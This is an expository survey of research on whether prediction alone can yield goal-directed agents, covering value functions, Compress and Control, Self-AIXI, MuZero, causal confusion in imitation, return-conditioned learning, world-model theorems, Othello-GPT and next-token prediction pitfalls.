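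A general value function learns one long-run prediction directly instead of simulating each step. It estimates how much of a signal, such as the current that the arm's motors draw, will accumulate under a chosen policy and discount factor γ. The usual method is temporal-difference learning, which moves each estimate towards the next signal plus γ times the next estimate. If the next signal is 0.5, the next estimate is 2 and γ is 0.9, the target is 2.3.

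A perfect predictor determines every general value function whose policy meets the condition on actions, but someone has to choose which ones to learn separately. In *What's a good prediction?*, Kearney, Koop and Pilarski (2020) argue that accuracy is a poor guide to that choice. They compare two estimates of a signal that switches on and off. The first rises before the signal does, while the second repeats the signal's latest value. The second has the lower measured error, but it's useless for avoiding collisions because it rises only after one has happened.

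The same problem appeared in the video game Minecraft, where an agent in a walled pen learned to predict whether it would touch something if it reached out. One version used the pixels it could see. The other had a single constant input, so its predictions could reflect only what had happened recently. The second version scored better on a standard error estimate, but predictions about touching something to the left or right were badly wrong when they were built on its output. This problem affects only imperfect predictors, which include all real ones.

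### Compress and Control

*Compress and Control* (Veness, Bellemare and colleagues, 2015) obtains a value in a third way. It estimates the probability of the present situation given the return, rather than predicting the return from the situation. The method works with any density model (a model that assigns probabilities to whole situations), and even with an ordinary file compressor.

An agent follows a policy and records each situation s, action a and return z, where the return here is the plain sum of the next m rewards. The method sorts the situations into groups with the same action and the same return, and trains a separate density model on each group. It also learns how often each return follows each action. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a return in a new situation:

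P(z | s, a) = P(s | z, a) × P(z | a) / Σ P(s | z′, a) × P(z′ | a),

where the sum runs over all possible returns z′. Multiplying each return by its probability and adding up the results gives the value of the action.

Suppose that a grip succeeds on 20% of parcels and the only returns are 0 and 1. A compressor trained on frames that came before successes reduces the current frame to 1,000 bits, while one trained on frames that came before failures needs 1,003. Saving three bits means that the frame is 2³ = 8 times as probable before a success. The estimated value of using the grip now is therefore

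(8 × 0.2) / (8 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.8) = 0.67.

Veness and colleagues proved that the estimates converge to the true values. The proof requires a fixed policy, finitely many situations, actions and returns, and density models that also converge. The agent must also be able to get from any situation to any other, which a permanently broken robot can't do, and must keep coming back to each one without being locked into a fixed cycle.

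They then used the method to play Atari games, usually choosing the action with the highest estimate and otherwise choosing one at random. This breaks the first condition, since the policy changes whenever the estimates do, but the method still worked. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, agents using the Lempel-Ziv file compressor averaged −0.09 after two million steps, about level with the computer opponent. A simple model of image patches averaged 3.29, and a weak pixel model averaged −17.87. A more sophisticated density model learned to play Pong almost perfectly and did well at Freeway and Q\*bert.

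The same type of density model failed when a search program used it to simulate the game step by step. The best agent built this way never scored above −14 in Pong and was no better than random in the other two games, despite using far more computation. This is good evidence that extracting values from a predictor depends heavily on the method, and that a model too inaccurate for long simulations can still give useful values.

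Compress and Control is weaker evidence for replacement because it groups the data by return before fitting any density model, so someone has already specified what matters. The computation required also grows with the number of possible returns, which can grow exponentially with the horizon when rewards are discounted.

### Self-AIXI: predicting one's own improvements

AIXI is Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent. It predicts its environment with a mixture like Solomonoff's and searches all possible plans for the best one. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) proposes Self-AIXI, which replaces nearly all of the search with more prediction.

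Self-AIXI has a second mixture, made up of policies, which predicts the agent's own actions. At each step, the agent calculates the expected return of every available action, assuming it will act afterwards as this mixture predicts. It takes the action with the highest expected return. That action becomes part of the history, and the policies that gave it a high probability gain weight.

In the left-right example, suppose the mixture begins with a weight of 0.99 on the recorded policy and 0.01 on always going right. The agent goes right each time, because right has the higher expected return:

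| Right turns so far | Weight on "always right" | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 2.65 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 7.9 |

At each step, the agent acts a little better than the mixture predicted, and the mixture then learns to predict the better behaviour. The expected return soon approaches 8, although the agent only compares options for its next action.

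Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's expected return approaches AIXI's over time, under two assumptions. The mixture of policies must include Self-AIXI's own policy, and the agent must be "sensible off-policy". The second assumption concerns the agent's shortfall from the best possible return. On average, the shortfall after whichever action makes it largest must be less than 1/γ times the shortfall on the path the agent actually takes, where γ is the discount factor. This allows a shortfall about 11% larger at γ = 0.9 but only about 1% larger at γ = 0.99, so the assumption is demanding for agents that look far ahead. They conjecture that it holds outside exotic cases.

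The full version of Self-AIXI is also impossible to compute. In small experiments, an approximation of it outperformed an approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two.

This is the theoretical result closest to the replacement claim. The agent learns only by prediction, and the only addition is a rule to choose the action with the highest expected return. But the rule works so well because the agent's choices become training data. A predictor trained on a fixed log would keep assigning left a 90% probability, however often someone picked the better action. The expected returns are also averages over whole futures, so estimating them for a real environment brings back all the difficulties of long horizons.

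### Planning with much less than full prediction

A full predictor determines values, but a model can also give correct values without predicting observations. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) describes the best-known example, a game-playing program called MuZero. MuZero turns the board or screen into a list of numbers, its hidden state. Given a possible action, it calculates the next hidden state and predicts the immediate reward, the value and the policy (which moves its own search would favour). It uses these to search through possible continuations before each move.

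Training compares MuZero's three predictions with what happened in real games and with the results of its searches, over five steps at a time. The hidden state doesn't have to contain enough information to redraw the screen. MuZero matched the superhuman play of AlphaZero, an earlier program, in Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules, which AlphaZero had. It also set a new record across 57 Atari games, where earlier systems that planned by predicting pixels had lagged behind.

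*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) explains why this can work. Planning programs usually improve a value estimate v by replacing it with the expected next reward plus γ times v in the next situation. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and functions v if they give the same result in this calculation for every policy and function in the set. A planner that uses only those policies and functions gets the same results from both models, even if one is wrong about everything else.

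In a world with 100 situations and 4 actions, a complete table of transitions has 40,000 probabilities. Correctly updating ten functions after every action in every situation imposes only 4,000 equations on these probabilities, which leaves most of the table undetermined.

Grimm and colleagues also proved that when a network is too small to represent the true environment, the version with the lowest log loss may get the values wrong even though another version of the same size would get them exactly right. A model that uses its limited capacity on cardboard texture and misses the mark that decides the reward is one case of this. In their experiments on two grid games and on balancing a pole, models trained for value equivalence led to better policies than models trained to predict transitions, and the advantage was greatest for the smallest models.

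A year later, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) weakened the requirement further in *Proper Value Equivalence*, so that a model only has to give the correct long-run value of each policy. One such model of a grid world allowed diagonal moves that the real grid forbids, but its errors cancelled out. If a model gives the correct value for every deterministic policy, the best policy in the model is also best in the real environment.

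MuZero's training falls well short of that because it limits the error only for MuZero's current policy. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect in three small games. Even for MuZero's own policy, the value error was close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily up to the longest horizon tested, five or ten steps. The error was larger for action sequences that MuZero was unlikely to choose. In two of the games, models from early in training also gave very inaccurate values for the better policies that the same program learned later.

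He and colleagues then removed the learned policy that guides MuZero's search, so that the search treated all actions alike. This unguided search worked to some extent in the pole-balancing game and failed completely in the other two, while the same search with a perfect model did far better. They concluded that the policy helps by keeping the search close to actions for which the model is accurate. In Go, however, Schrittwieser and colleagues kept the learned policy and found that searches using MuZero's model did as well as searches using a perfect one, even with about a hundred times the search time used in training.

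### When the reward changes

A value-equivalent model leaves out whatever doesn't affect the reward. When the warehouse owner starts to care about dropped parcels, it has the same weakness as a robot arm trained only on the old reward. A model that predicts whole camera frames needs only a rule for calculating the new reward from those frames.

The designer could instead train a new value-equivalent model, if the old log is still available and shows the drops. So the loss of generality often means that a new goal takes more time and computing power, rather than that information is permanently lost. It matters most if goals change too often for retraining, or if someone wants to compare many goals before choosing one. In Go the reward never changes, so MuZero loses nothing by leaving out information irrelevant to that reward.

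This saving disappears if a model must give correct values for every policy and every reward, because it then needs the correct transition probabilities throughout. For any policy and any function v, setting the reward to v minus γ times the expected value of v at the next step makes v that policy's value function. In the world with 100 situations and 4 actions, each independent function adds 400 equations, so 100 such functions determine the whole table of transition probabilities. A designer who can name ten functions that might matter needs at most a tenth of those equations, but one who can't name any in advance has to learn the full predictor.

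## Why predicting actions differs from choosing them

A perfect predictor of the parcel arm's log contains the recorded policy, and sending its predicted commands to the motors makes the arm imitate the operator. But imitation can fail even when every prediction is correct, because the operator may have known something that the log leaves out. A popular way to do better than the operator is to use the predictor to find which action usually comes before a high return. This can also fail, because the high return may have depended on luck.

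### Two buttons and a hidden signal

Suppose a machine has two buttons. In each round it picks one at random to be the winner, and a light shows which one. A demonstrator who can see the light always presses the winning button. The log contains the presses and the prizes but not the light.

A predictor trained on this log learns that the demonstrator presses each button half the time, and that

P(win | left) = P(win | right) = 1.

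Both are true of the demonstrator. But when the button presses are sampled from the predictor instead, it expects to win every round and wins only half, because it chooses without the light.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, analyse the same problem with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. They distinguish an action that the model observes from an intervention, an action that the agent sets itself. Write θ for the winning button and do(left) for the learner's own press. Then

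P(win | left) = Σ P(win | θ, left) × P(θ | left) = 1,

P(win | do(left)) = Σ P(win | θ, left) × P(θ) = 1/2.

Only the last factor differs. The demonstrator's press reveals the winning button because the demonstrator saw the light. The probability that left is the winner stays at 1/2 after the learner's own press, which provides no information about the winner.

The log doesn't determine the second number, the learner's win rate. A different machine, on which both buttons always win and the demonstrator presses them at random, would produce exactly the same log, yet the learner would win every round. The containment claim therefore fails in this case, even for a perfect predictor with unlimited data. Working out the value of the learner's press requires knowing or assuming why the demonstrator pressed each button. Occasional mistakes by the demonstrator don't solve the problem. If the demonstrator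 slips in 10% of rounds on the original machine, the log shows a 90% success rate for each button, but the learner still wins only half the time.

The problem disappears if the learner can also see the light, or more generally if its observations include everything that influenced both the action and its result. If the observations reveal most of these influences, the problem is small. A rich environment therefore helps here too, but people also act on memories, intentions and private knowledge that cameras don't record.

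### Learning from one's own actions

Over many rounds the mistake can get worse, because the learner's past actions become part of the record it predicts from. Ortega and colleagues show this with a five-armed slot machine. One arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The demonstrator knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The learner imitates the demonstrator without knowing which arm is best.

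Suppose the learner pulls arm 3. A demonstrator would be six times as likely to do this if arm 3 were the best. If the learner counts its own pull as evidence, it therefore multiplies the odds of arm 3 by six, before even seeing the result. A payout should triple the odds and a failure should divide them by three, which gives these changes in the odds of arm 3 against any other arm:

| Result of pulling arm 3 | Own pull counted as evidence | Only the result counted |
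|---|---|---|
| Pays out | × 18 | × 3 |
| Doesn't pay out | × 2 | × 1/3 |

A learner that counts its own pulls becomes more confident in arm 3 even when arm 3 fails. In one simulated run, it pulled arm 3 on 19 of 20 turns and won five times, although arm 1 was the best. It settled mainly on a wrong arm in two of the three runs shown. When the learner updated only on results, it pulled the best arm on at least four of the last five turns in all three runs.

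Ortega and colleagues write that "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects". They imagine a language model acting as a fast-food assistant that makes up the sentence "Cheeseburgers are on the menu". In human text, the person who wrote such a sentence had probably read the menu. If the model treats its own sentence the same way, it will take its guess as evidence about the menu, and may repeat the claim after a customer has corrected it.

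They also propose a way to train a model without this error. The learner chooses an action, the demonstrator says what they would have done at that point, and log loss penalises the learner for giving the demonstrator's choice a low probability. The conversation or task continues from the learner's action, so the learner observes the results of its own choices. But this requires a demonstrator to be present during training. If the learner departs from a recording, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next, and another recording that begins with the learner's action may come from a round with a different hidden signal. In 2021 Ortega and colleagues called learning to adapt from recordings alone an open problem.

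### Asking for a high return

Even without hidden signals, imitation only reproduces the recorded policy. Return conditioning is meant to improve on that policy while still training only by prediction. The engineer labels each recorded action with the return that followed, and trains a model to predict the action from the situation and the return. To use the model, the engineer enters a high return, and the arm takes the predicted action.

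Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, use Bayes' rule to work out what a perfect model of this kind would do in situation s when asked for return g:

P(a | s, g) = P(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s).

The model starts from the recorded policy and gives more weight to actions that made this exact return likely. It doesn't compare the actions' average returns.

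Suppose an agent can gamble, which pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, or take a safe option that always pays 5. The log contains each choice half the time. Every record with a return of 10 comes from a gamble, so asking for 10 makes the agent gamble every time:

| Return requested | Action chosen | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| None (imitation) | Each half the time | 3 |
| 10 | Gamble | 1 |
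| 5 | Safe option | 5 |

Asking for the best return in the log is worse than plain imitation here. The log contains enough to work out that the gamble returns 1 on average, but asking for the best return leaves out the gambles that returned nothing.

Asking for 5 works in this example, but only because the gamble never pays 5. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives a case with a safe option that always pays 1 and a gamble that sometimes pays 1 but loses 2.5 on average. A third of the records with a return of 1 come from that gamble. An agent asked for 1 therefore takes the gamble a third of the time and averages −2.5 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = −0.17, however much data the model is trained on.

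Sometimes the best behaviour can't be produced by asking for any particular return. The parcel arm can only get a return of 0 or 1 for each parcel. Asking for 1 raises its use of the slow grip, the better of its two, from 10% to 0.08/0.26, or 31%. Its average return rises from 0.26 to 0.38, but always using the slow grip would give 0.8.

The engineer could let the improved arm collect new records, retrain the model on them and ask for 1 again. Each round multiplies the odds of the slow grip by four, so after three rounds the arm uses it 88% of the time. But this is learning by trial and error from rewards, and it wouldn't stop the gambler from gambling.

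Ortega and colleagues treat return conditioning as another case of mistaking one's own choice for evidence. If a recorded agent got a return of 10, its gamble must have paid out. An engineer who enters 10 as the desired return has learned nothing about whether the next gamble will pay out, but the model predicts actions as if that gamble were already known to succeed.

### When asking works

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that return conditioning is sound under three conditions. The recorded policy must reach the requested return with some probability α > 0 from each starting situation. The environment must be nearly deterministic, so that at each step there is at most a small probability ε that an action has an unusual result. And the request must go down by each reward as the agent receives it, so that an agent asked for 10 that has already earned 4 is now asking for 6. If all rewards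 lie between 0 and 1 and the task lasts H steps, the agent's average return falls short of the request by at most

ε × (1/α + 2) × H².

If nothing is random except the starting situation, the bound is zero, and asking for the best possible return gives the best possible behaviour. With a little randomness, the guarantee depends heavily on the length of the task. If ε is 0.0001 and one record in a hundred reaches the requested return, the shortfall over 10 steps is at most about 1, out of a possible return of 10. Over 100 steps the bound is 102, which is more than the largest possible return, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The bound includes the factor 1/α because the rarer a return is, the more of its examples may be due to luck.

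These results assume unlimited data. With finite data, even a task without randomness can be impractical to learn. In an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, the first action leads to one of two places. In the better place, the right action earns a reward of 1 at each step, but the recorded agent takes it only a tenth of the time. In the worse place, the right action earns 0.5, and the recorded agent takes it half the time. In either place, one wrong action ends all further reward. Modest returns are more common in the worse place, so asking for one usually sends the agent there. Only the better place can produce a return above half the number of steps, and in a 20-step task such a return occurs less than once in ten billion attempts.

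A method that works out values one step at a time can find the better route without a record of a complete success, because the log shows what each action does. A model that predicts single steps could also find it if someone used the model to simulate different choices. Return conditioning needs a record of the whole success, and it generally cannot join the good first half of one record to the good second half of another. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that an agent's results tend to follow the requested return until the request exceeds roughly the best return in the data, and then drop sharply.

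Paster and colleagues give a more general condition for environments with randomness. For a perfectly trained model, an agent can reliably meet a request exactly when

P(next situation | past) = P(next situation | past, request met).

Knowing that a record met the request must not help predict chance events. "The return was 10" fails this test because it raises the probability that the gamble paid out from 0.1 to 1, while "The agent took the safe option" passes.

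Their method, ESPER, sorts the records into groups so that a record's group helps to predict its actions but not its luck. It then replaces each record's return with the average return of its group. In the grip example, records of the fast grip would all get the label 0.2 and records of the slow grip 0.8, so asking for 0.8 would make the arm always use the slow grip. The repair is sound, but each label estimates the value of behaving in a certain way. The method therefore has to estimate values before it trains the policy, and someone still has to ask for the highest one.

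### Imitation as a complete theory of agents

One response to these problems is to stop defining purposeful behaviour as maximising reward. *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) describes an ideal agent that only extends patterns. Like Solomonoff's predictor, it uses a weighted mixture of programs, but each program generates whole histories, including the agent's actions. Only observations change the weights, in line with the rule from 2021. The agent draws its next action from the weighted average of the programs' predictions.

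Two programs may predict the same observations but recommend opposite actions. An agent that never counts actions as evidence can't learn from what it sees which program to follow. Ortega's solution lets the agent sometimes watch someone else act in its place. For example, a coin flip before each parcel could determine whether the operator or the learner controls the arm. The learner has to fix its probabilities for the next command without knowing the result of the flip. If the operator acts, the learner observes the command and can learn from it. If the learner acts, the theory compares its command with what the operator would have done.

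Because the coin is independent of what the operator would do, the learner's errors on the operator's turns are representative of its errors on its own turns. Errors on the operator's turns have a fixed limit, by the same argument that limits the excess log loss of Solomonoff's predictor. Let D be the divergence on one of the learner's turns, meaning the expected extra log loss from using the learner's probabilities to predict the operator. Then, over an unlimited number of turns,

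Σ E[D] ≤ r × C,

where C is minus the natural logarithm of the weight that the learner first gave to the true source, and r is an upper limit on the odds that the learner acts. If that weight was 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, C is 693. With a fair coin, r is 1. If the operator's choice is always predictable in principle, the learner can then expect to differ from the operator at most 693 times, ever. If the learner acts on 90% of turns, r is 9 and the limit is about 6,240. If the operator never takes a turn, there is no limit.

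The guarantee can fail when the choice of who acts depends on something the learner can't see, for example if an operator uses hidden information to identify awkward parcels and takes over only for those. It can also fail when a cue reveals whose turn it is, because what the learner picks up while watching may not carry over to its own turns. The theorem also assumes that the world responds to an action in the same way whoever takes it. The two-button machine breaks that assumption, since pressing the left button always wins for the demonstrator but wins only half the time for the learner.

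Maximising reward is one pattern such an agent could learn. The world might present small decision problems, each with its own rewards, and follow each one with the best possible plan. After finitely many mistakes, the ideal agent would produce the best plan itself, even for problems it had never seen. Ortega lists other patterns it could learn the same way, such as obeying a safety limit, following a set of rules or knowing when to apologise.

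This is a strong argument that prediction can lead to goal-directed behaviour. It supports the replacement claim less than it may seem to, because the agent needs examples of the best plans. Whoever or whatever solved the example problems had a reward objective, even though the agent has none. The theorem also limits how far the agent's behaviour can be from the operator's, rather than from the best behaviour, so the parcel arm would copy its operator's preference for the worse grip. Ortega says explicitly that the results guarantee neither the best long-run reward nor safety.

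### Agents that predict themselves but plan for reward

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) also start from one predictor of actions and observations, but they disagree with Ortega on both main points. Their agents choose actions by planning for reward and count their own actions as evidence.

In Meulemans and colleagues' theory, each hypothesis is a "universe", which describes the agent together with everything around it. To plan, the agent replaces its predictions about its own actions with the policy it is considering, keeps its predictions about what follows, and looks for the policy with the highest expected return. A version that needs less computation plans a fixed number of steps ahead and assumes that the agent will then act as it predicts, much as Self-AIXI does. However, Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from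 its beliefs about the world, whereas in this theory an action can change both kinds of belief.

They want this because other agents may be similar to the one making the decision. Suppose two copies of a program each choose whether to cooperate. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 3. An agent that treats the other's choice as fixed should always defect, because defecting gets it 1 more whatever the other does. Now suppose the agent thinks the other will make the same choice with probability c. It expects 2c from cooperating and 3 − 2c from defecting, so cooperating is better if c is above 0.75. A copy will almost certainly make the same choice, so two copies that reason this way cooperate and get 2 each instead of 1.

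The two-button machine seems to count against Meulemans and colleagues. An agent that had learned only from the demonstrator's log would expect its own press to win. They can answer that the agent will soon lose some rounds and learn from them. They prove that the agent's predictions converge to the truth if its hypotheses include the true universe, including the agent itself. This condition also explains much of the disagreement over the slot machine. Every hypothesis in that example describes someone who knows the best arm, so none describes the learner. Under a hypothesis about an agent that doesn't know the best arm, the agent's pulls would not be evidence of which arm is best. Treating its own actions as evidence is dangerous for a model mainly when it has learned only from better-informed people, as models trained on human records often have.

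They prove that their theory has another weakness. Convergence applies only to the events the agent experiences. If an agent believes that departing from its usual behaviour would be a sign that it lives in a bad universe, it never departs from that behaviour and never finds out whether the belief was wrong. For any deterministic policy, there are beliefs that make an agent stick to it in this way. Trying actions at random can correct such beliefs, but can also cause irreversible damage.

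They also disprove the conjecture that Self-AIXI's extra assumption holds in all but exotic cases. Agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead, as Self-AIXI does, can fail to reach the best behaviour even with a Solomonoff-style preference for short programs. The counterexample depends on measuring program length in a specially chosen programming language. An agent whose planning horizon keeps growing avoids the failure. So the result that came closest to replacing planning with self-prediction needs either a further assumption or more planning.

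*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes an agent, AIQI, that predicts even less. It predicts the return that will follow each possible action, without separately modeling the environment. It usually picks the action with the largest predicted return and sometimes explores. In the limit, its choices are the best available, again if its hypotheses include the truth. As in the theory of Meulemans and colleagues, the agent learns only by predicting, and reward enters through the rule for choosing actions.

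### Capable agents must contain a model

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that even a policy can count as implicitly containing a model of the world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a precise version of this idea in *General agents contain world models*. Their agent receives a goal, such as reaching one situation and then another, and chooses actions to achieve it. The agent can be imperfect, but for every goal with up to n stages, its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

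Someone can then find out what the agent knows about its environment by offering it choices between goals. For instance, the arm might have to decide between "at most 30 successes in 100 grips" and "more than 30 successes in 100 grips". A capable agent will usually go for the goal it is more likely to reach. If its choice switches when the number is about 80, the grip must succeed about 80% of the time. Richens and colleagues show that, with suitable goals, this recovers the probability P of any result of any action, with an error of at most

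√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.25 with 10 stages, 0.075 with 100 and 0.0075 with 10,000. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent must have an accurate model if it can do so for goals with enough stages. But that model may still be inaccurate about rare events. If the arm jams once in a thousand grips, the maximum error with 100 stages and δ = 0.1 is 0.0047, almost five times the true probability.

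An agent that only pursues immediate results needs no such model. It needs to know which action is more likely to work at the next step, but not how likely, and Richens and colleagues prove that its choices give no useful bounds on the probabilities. They also tested their method for recovering the probabilities in a random world with 20 situations and 5 actions. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error fell as the agents learned to reach longer goals.

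The theorem shows that general ability requires a predictive model, not that a predictive model produces general ability. Richens and colleagues compare their result with planning, which derives a policy from a model and a goal, whereas their method derives the model from the policy and the goal. In both cases someone has to supply the goal. The same model of how parcels move could guide a robot arm to sort them or to drop them all on the floor, so the model alone can't determine what the arm will do.

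Adding a goal determines the best policy in principle, but the agent still has to find it. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent that has learned a good model may still fail their test because it plans badly.

The model in the theorem also contains more than a log may provide, because it gives the correct result of every action in every situation, including actions that an operator never tried. The proof assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment, which on the two-button machine would include the light. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state.

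The theorem also does not depend on how the agent acquired its ability, so an agent trained only by RL on enough different goals would have to contain the model too. The result therefore fits the thesis that reward is enough at least as well as it fits the strong view of prediction. If an agent needs the model anyway, training the model directly by prediction may well be more efficient, and Richens and colleagues see their theorem as a reason to design agents with explicit models.

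## Experiments in small worlds where the true rules are known

Richens and colleagues proved that a sufficiently general agent must contain a model of its world. Researchers have tried to find out whether training on prediction alone produces such a model through experiments with board games, street maps and puzzles.

### Boards that the network never saw

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips some of the opponent's discs. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT to predict the next move from the earlier ones. It received only the names of squares, without the rules or any picture of the board. After training on millions of random legal games, its top prediction was illegal about once in 10,000 moves.

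The researchers used probes to test whether the network kept track of the board. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some fact from a network's internal activity while the network itself stays fixed. These probes classified each square as black, white or empty, and the best were right for about 98% of squares. The researchers then edited the activity so that it represented a disc as the opposite colour. Othello-GPT went on to predict moves that were legal on the edited board, which showed that its predictions depended on this internal representation.

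Those probes were small neural networks, and simpler linear probes did much worse. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) traced the difference to the labels the probes were trained to predict. Othello-GPT represents whether a disc is "mine" or "yours" from the current player's point of view, which changes every turn, rather than whether it is black or white. With "mine" and "yours" as labels, linear probes work, and adding or subtracting a vector is enough to edit the model's representation of the board.

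Adam Karvonen extended this work to chess in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024). He trained a network with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in written records of human games. Linear probes correctly identified the contents of about 99% of the squares from the network's activations. A player's skill also affects which move they make, and probes could distinguish strong players from weak ones well above chance.

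Karvonen also found a direction in the network's activity that corresponds to skill, and adding it raised the win rate by up to 2.6 times. The gain was largest in games that opened with random moves. Such an opening suggests weak players, so an accurate predictor predicts more weak moves, and the unedited network plays them. The network could play better than it did by default, but someone had to intervene with that goal.

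### Playing better than the recorded players

Even without such edits, a predictor can beat the people it imitates. In *Transcendence* (2024), Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained chess networks only on games by players rated below a fixed limit, then had the networks choose the most probable move almost every time. Networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500, but one trained on players rated up to 1500 did no better than those players.

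The mechanism resembles a majority vote. Suppose that in some position every player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise makes one of six mistakes, each 10% of the time. A perfect predictor of their moves gives the best move a probability of 40%. Sampling from its predictions reproduces the players' error rate, but choosing the most probable move gives the best move every time.

Choosing the most probable action only works if the errors are scattered. If 60% of players fall into the same trap, a model that always chooses the most probable move will fall into it every time. The parcel arm's operator usually chose the worse grip, so always choosing the most probable command would lower the arm's average reward from 0.26 to 0.2. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the network limited to 1500 gained nothing because its training games were not diverse enough. The method needs no reward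 signal, which supports the claim that prediction can replace other training objectives, but it only removes noise from the recorded behaviour and can't correct a shared mistake.

In *VideoWorld* (2025), Zhongwei Ren and colleagues trained a system on unlabelled video of Go on a 9-by-9 board, without even a written record of the moves. The system learned to predict the next image of the board, and the new stone in that image was its move. With 300 million parameters and no search or reward, it reached what the researchers rate as a 5-dan professional level. It learned much better when it also had to summarise the coming visual changes in a compact code, probably because most of each frame repeats the one before. But as with Ortega's imitating agent, the examples came from players who were trying to win.

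### A puzzle that next-step training fails to learn

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a simple puzzle on which next-step prediction fails. Several paths of equal length lead out from one starting node. The model receives the links in shuffled order, the starting node, and a goal at the end of one path, and it has to write out the path to that goal. For example, if the paths are 3→8→5→1 and 3→6→9→4 and the goal is 1, the answer is 3, 8, 5, 1.

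During training, the network predicts each node while seeing the correct nodes before it:

| Node to predict | Nodes already shown | What the network needs to do |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | Trace back from the goal: 1 ← 5 ← 8 |
| 5 | 3, 8 | Look up the link that starts at 8 |
| 1 | 3, 8, 5 | Look up the link that starts at 5 |

Only the first choice requires planning. The look-up is simple and works for every later node, so the network learns it quickly. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's involuntary cues. When the network has to write the whole answer itself, it isn't given the correct first node, so it picks a path at random and usually follows it to the wrong end.

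The researchers trained networks of different designs on 200,000 graphs until the networks fitted the training data perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, accuracy was about 1/d, where d is the number of paths. When given a random first node, the networks nearly always followed its path, whether or not it led to the goal.

A perfect predictor would have zero log loss on the answer, while one that guesses the path would have a loss of log₂ d bits. The right solution therefore still has a lower loss, but training has trouble finding it. To predict the first node, a network must chain several look-ups backwards from the goal, and a chain with one wrong step does no better than a guess. With ten candidate operations for each of four steps, there are 10,000 combinations, and getting only three steps right does not reduce the loss. The network could have learned the steps one by one by predicting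 the later nodes, but the cheat has already reduced the loss on those nodes to almost zero.

*The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) proves that once a network has perfected the cheat, learning the first node is at least as hard as learning parity, which means deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones. Parity is notoriously hard to learn with the usual training methods.

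The simplest fix is to make the network write the answer backwards, because each node then follows from the previous one by a single look-up. Bachmann and Nagarajan found that this works, but someone has to know which order is easy. They also trained the network to predict the whole answer at once without seeing any of it, and it solved some of the easier graphs.

Hu and colleagues instead trained a network in two directions. It reads the beginning of a sequence forwards and the end backwards, then predicts both the item after the beginning and the item before the end. The network solved all three kinds of graph they tested, including one with two paths of 20 nodes. Without the backward reader or the backward prediction, its results were again no better than guessing. After training, the network isn't given the ending, so the backward task helps only by changing what the network learns.

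Training a network to predict slightly further ahead can be enough for it to learn to plan. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained networks on graphs with two paths of five nodes. Networks trained to predict one node at a time reached 50% accuracy regardless of the amount of data, while those trained to predict two reached 100% with half a million examples. For a simplified network, they proved that the extra prediction teaches the first layer to find the goal, and the second layer can then work backward from there.

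They also tested trees that branch at every node, where the cheat doesn't work. Ordinary next-step training began to succeed on these trees, but predicting further ahead still did better in most settings. On 3-SAT, a logic task where the network must find true-or-false values that satisfy a set of conditions, accuracy rose from 10.4% with next-step prediction to 87.5% when training covered seven steps ahead.

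The ranking of the methods changes between studies. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports that, on five paths of five nodes, a network trained to rank upcoming items by how soon they appear scored perfectly, while networks trained to predict four items failed. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), Teoh, Tomar and colleagues trained a network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next item. It scored close to 100% on seven paths of seven nodes, where the two-directional network began to fail. But Teoh and colleagues used 100 possible node labels and a fixed set of 200,000 examples, while *Efficient Joint Prediction of Multiple Future Tokens* (2025) used an easier version of the task with only 50 labels.

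All these objectives are still predictions, and a perfect next-step predictor also determines the correct predictions for two or seven steps ahead. The extra targets matter because real networks are imperfect, and the targets affect what a network learns first. The puzzle is therefore stronger evidence against training only on the next observation than against training only on prediction. The benefit has been small in ordinary text. When Teoh and colleagues trained language models with 1.3 billion parameters, their method raised average accuracy on multiple-choice tests from 58.8% to 59.2%.

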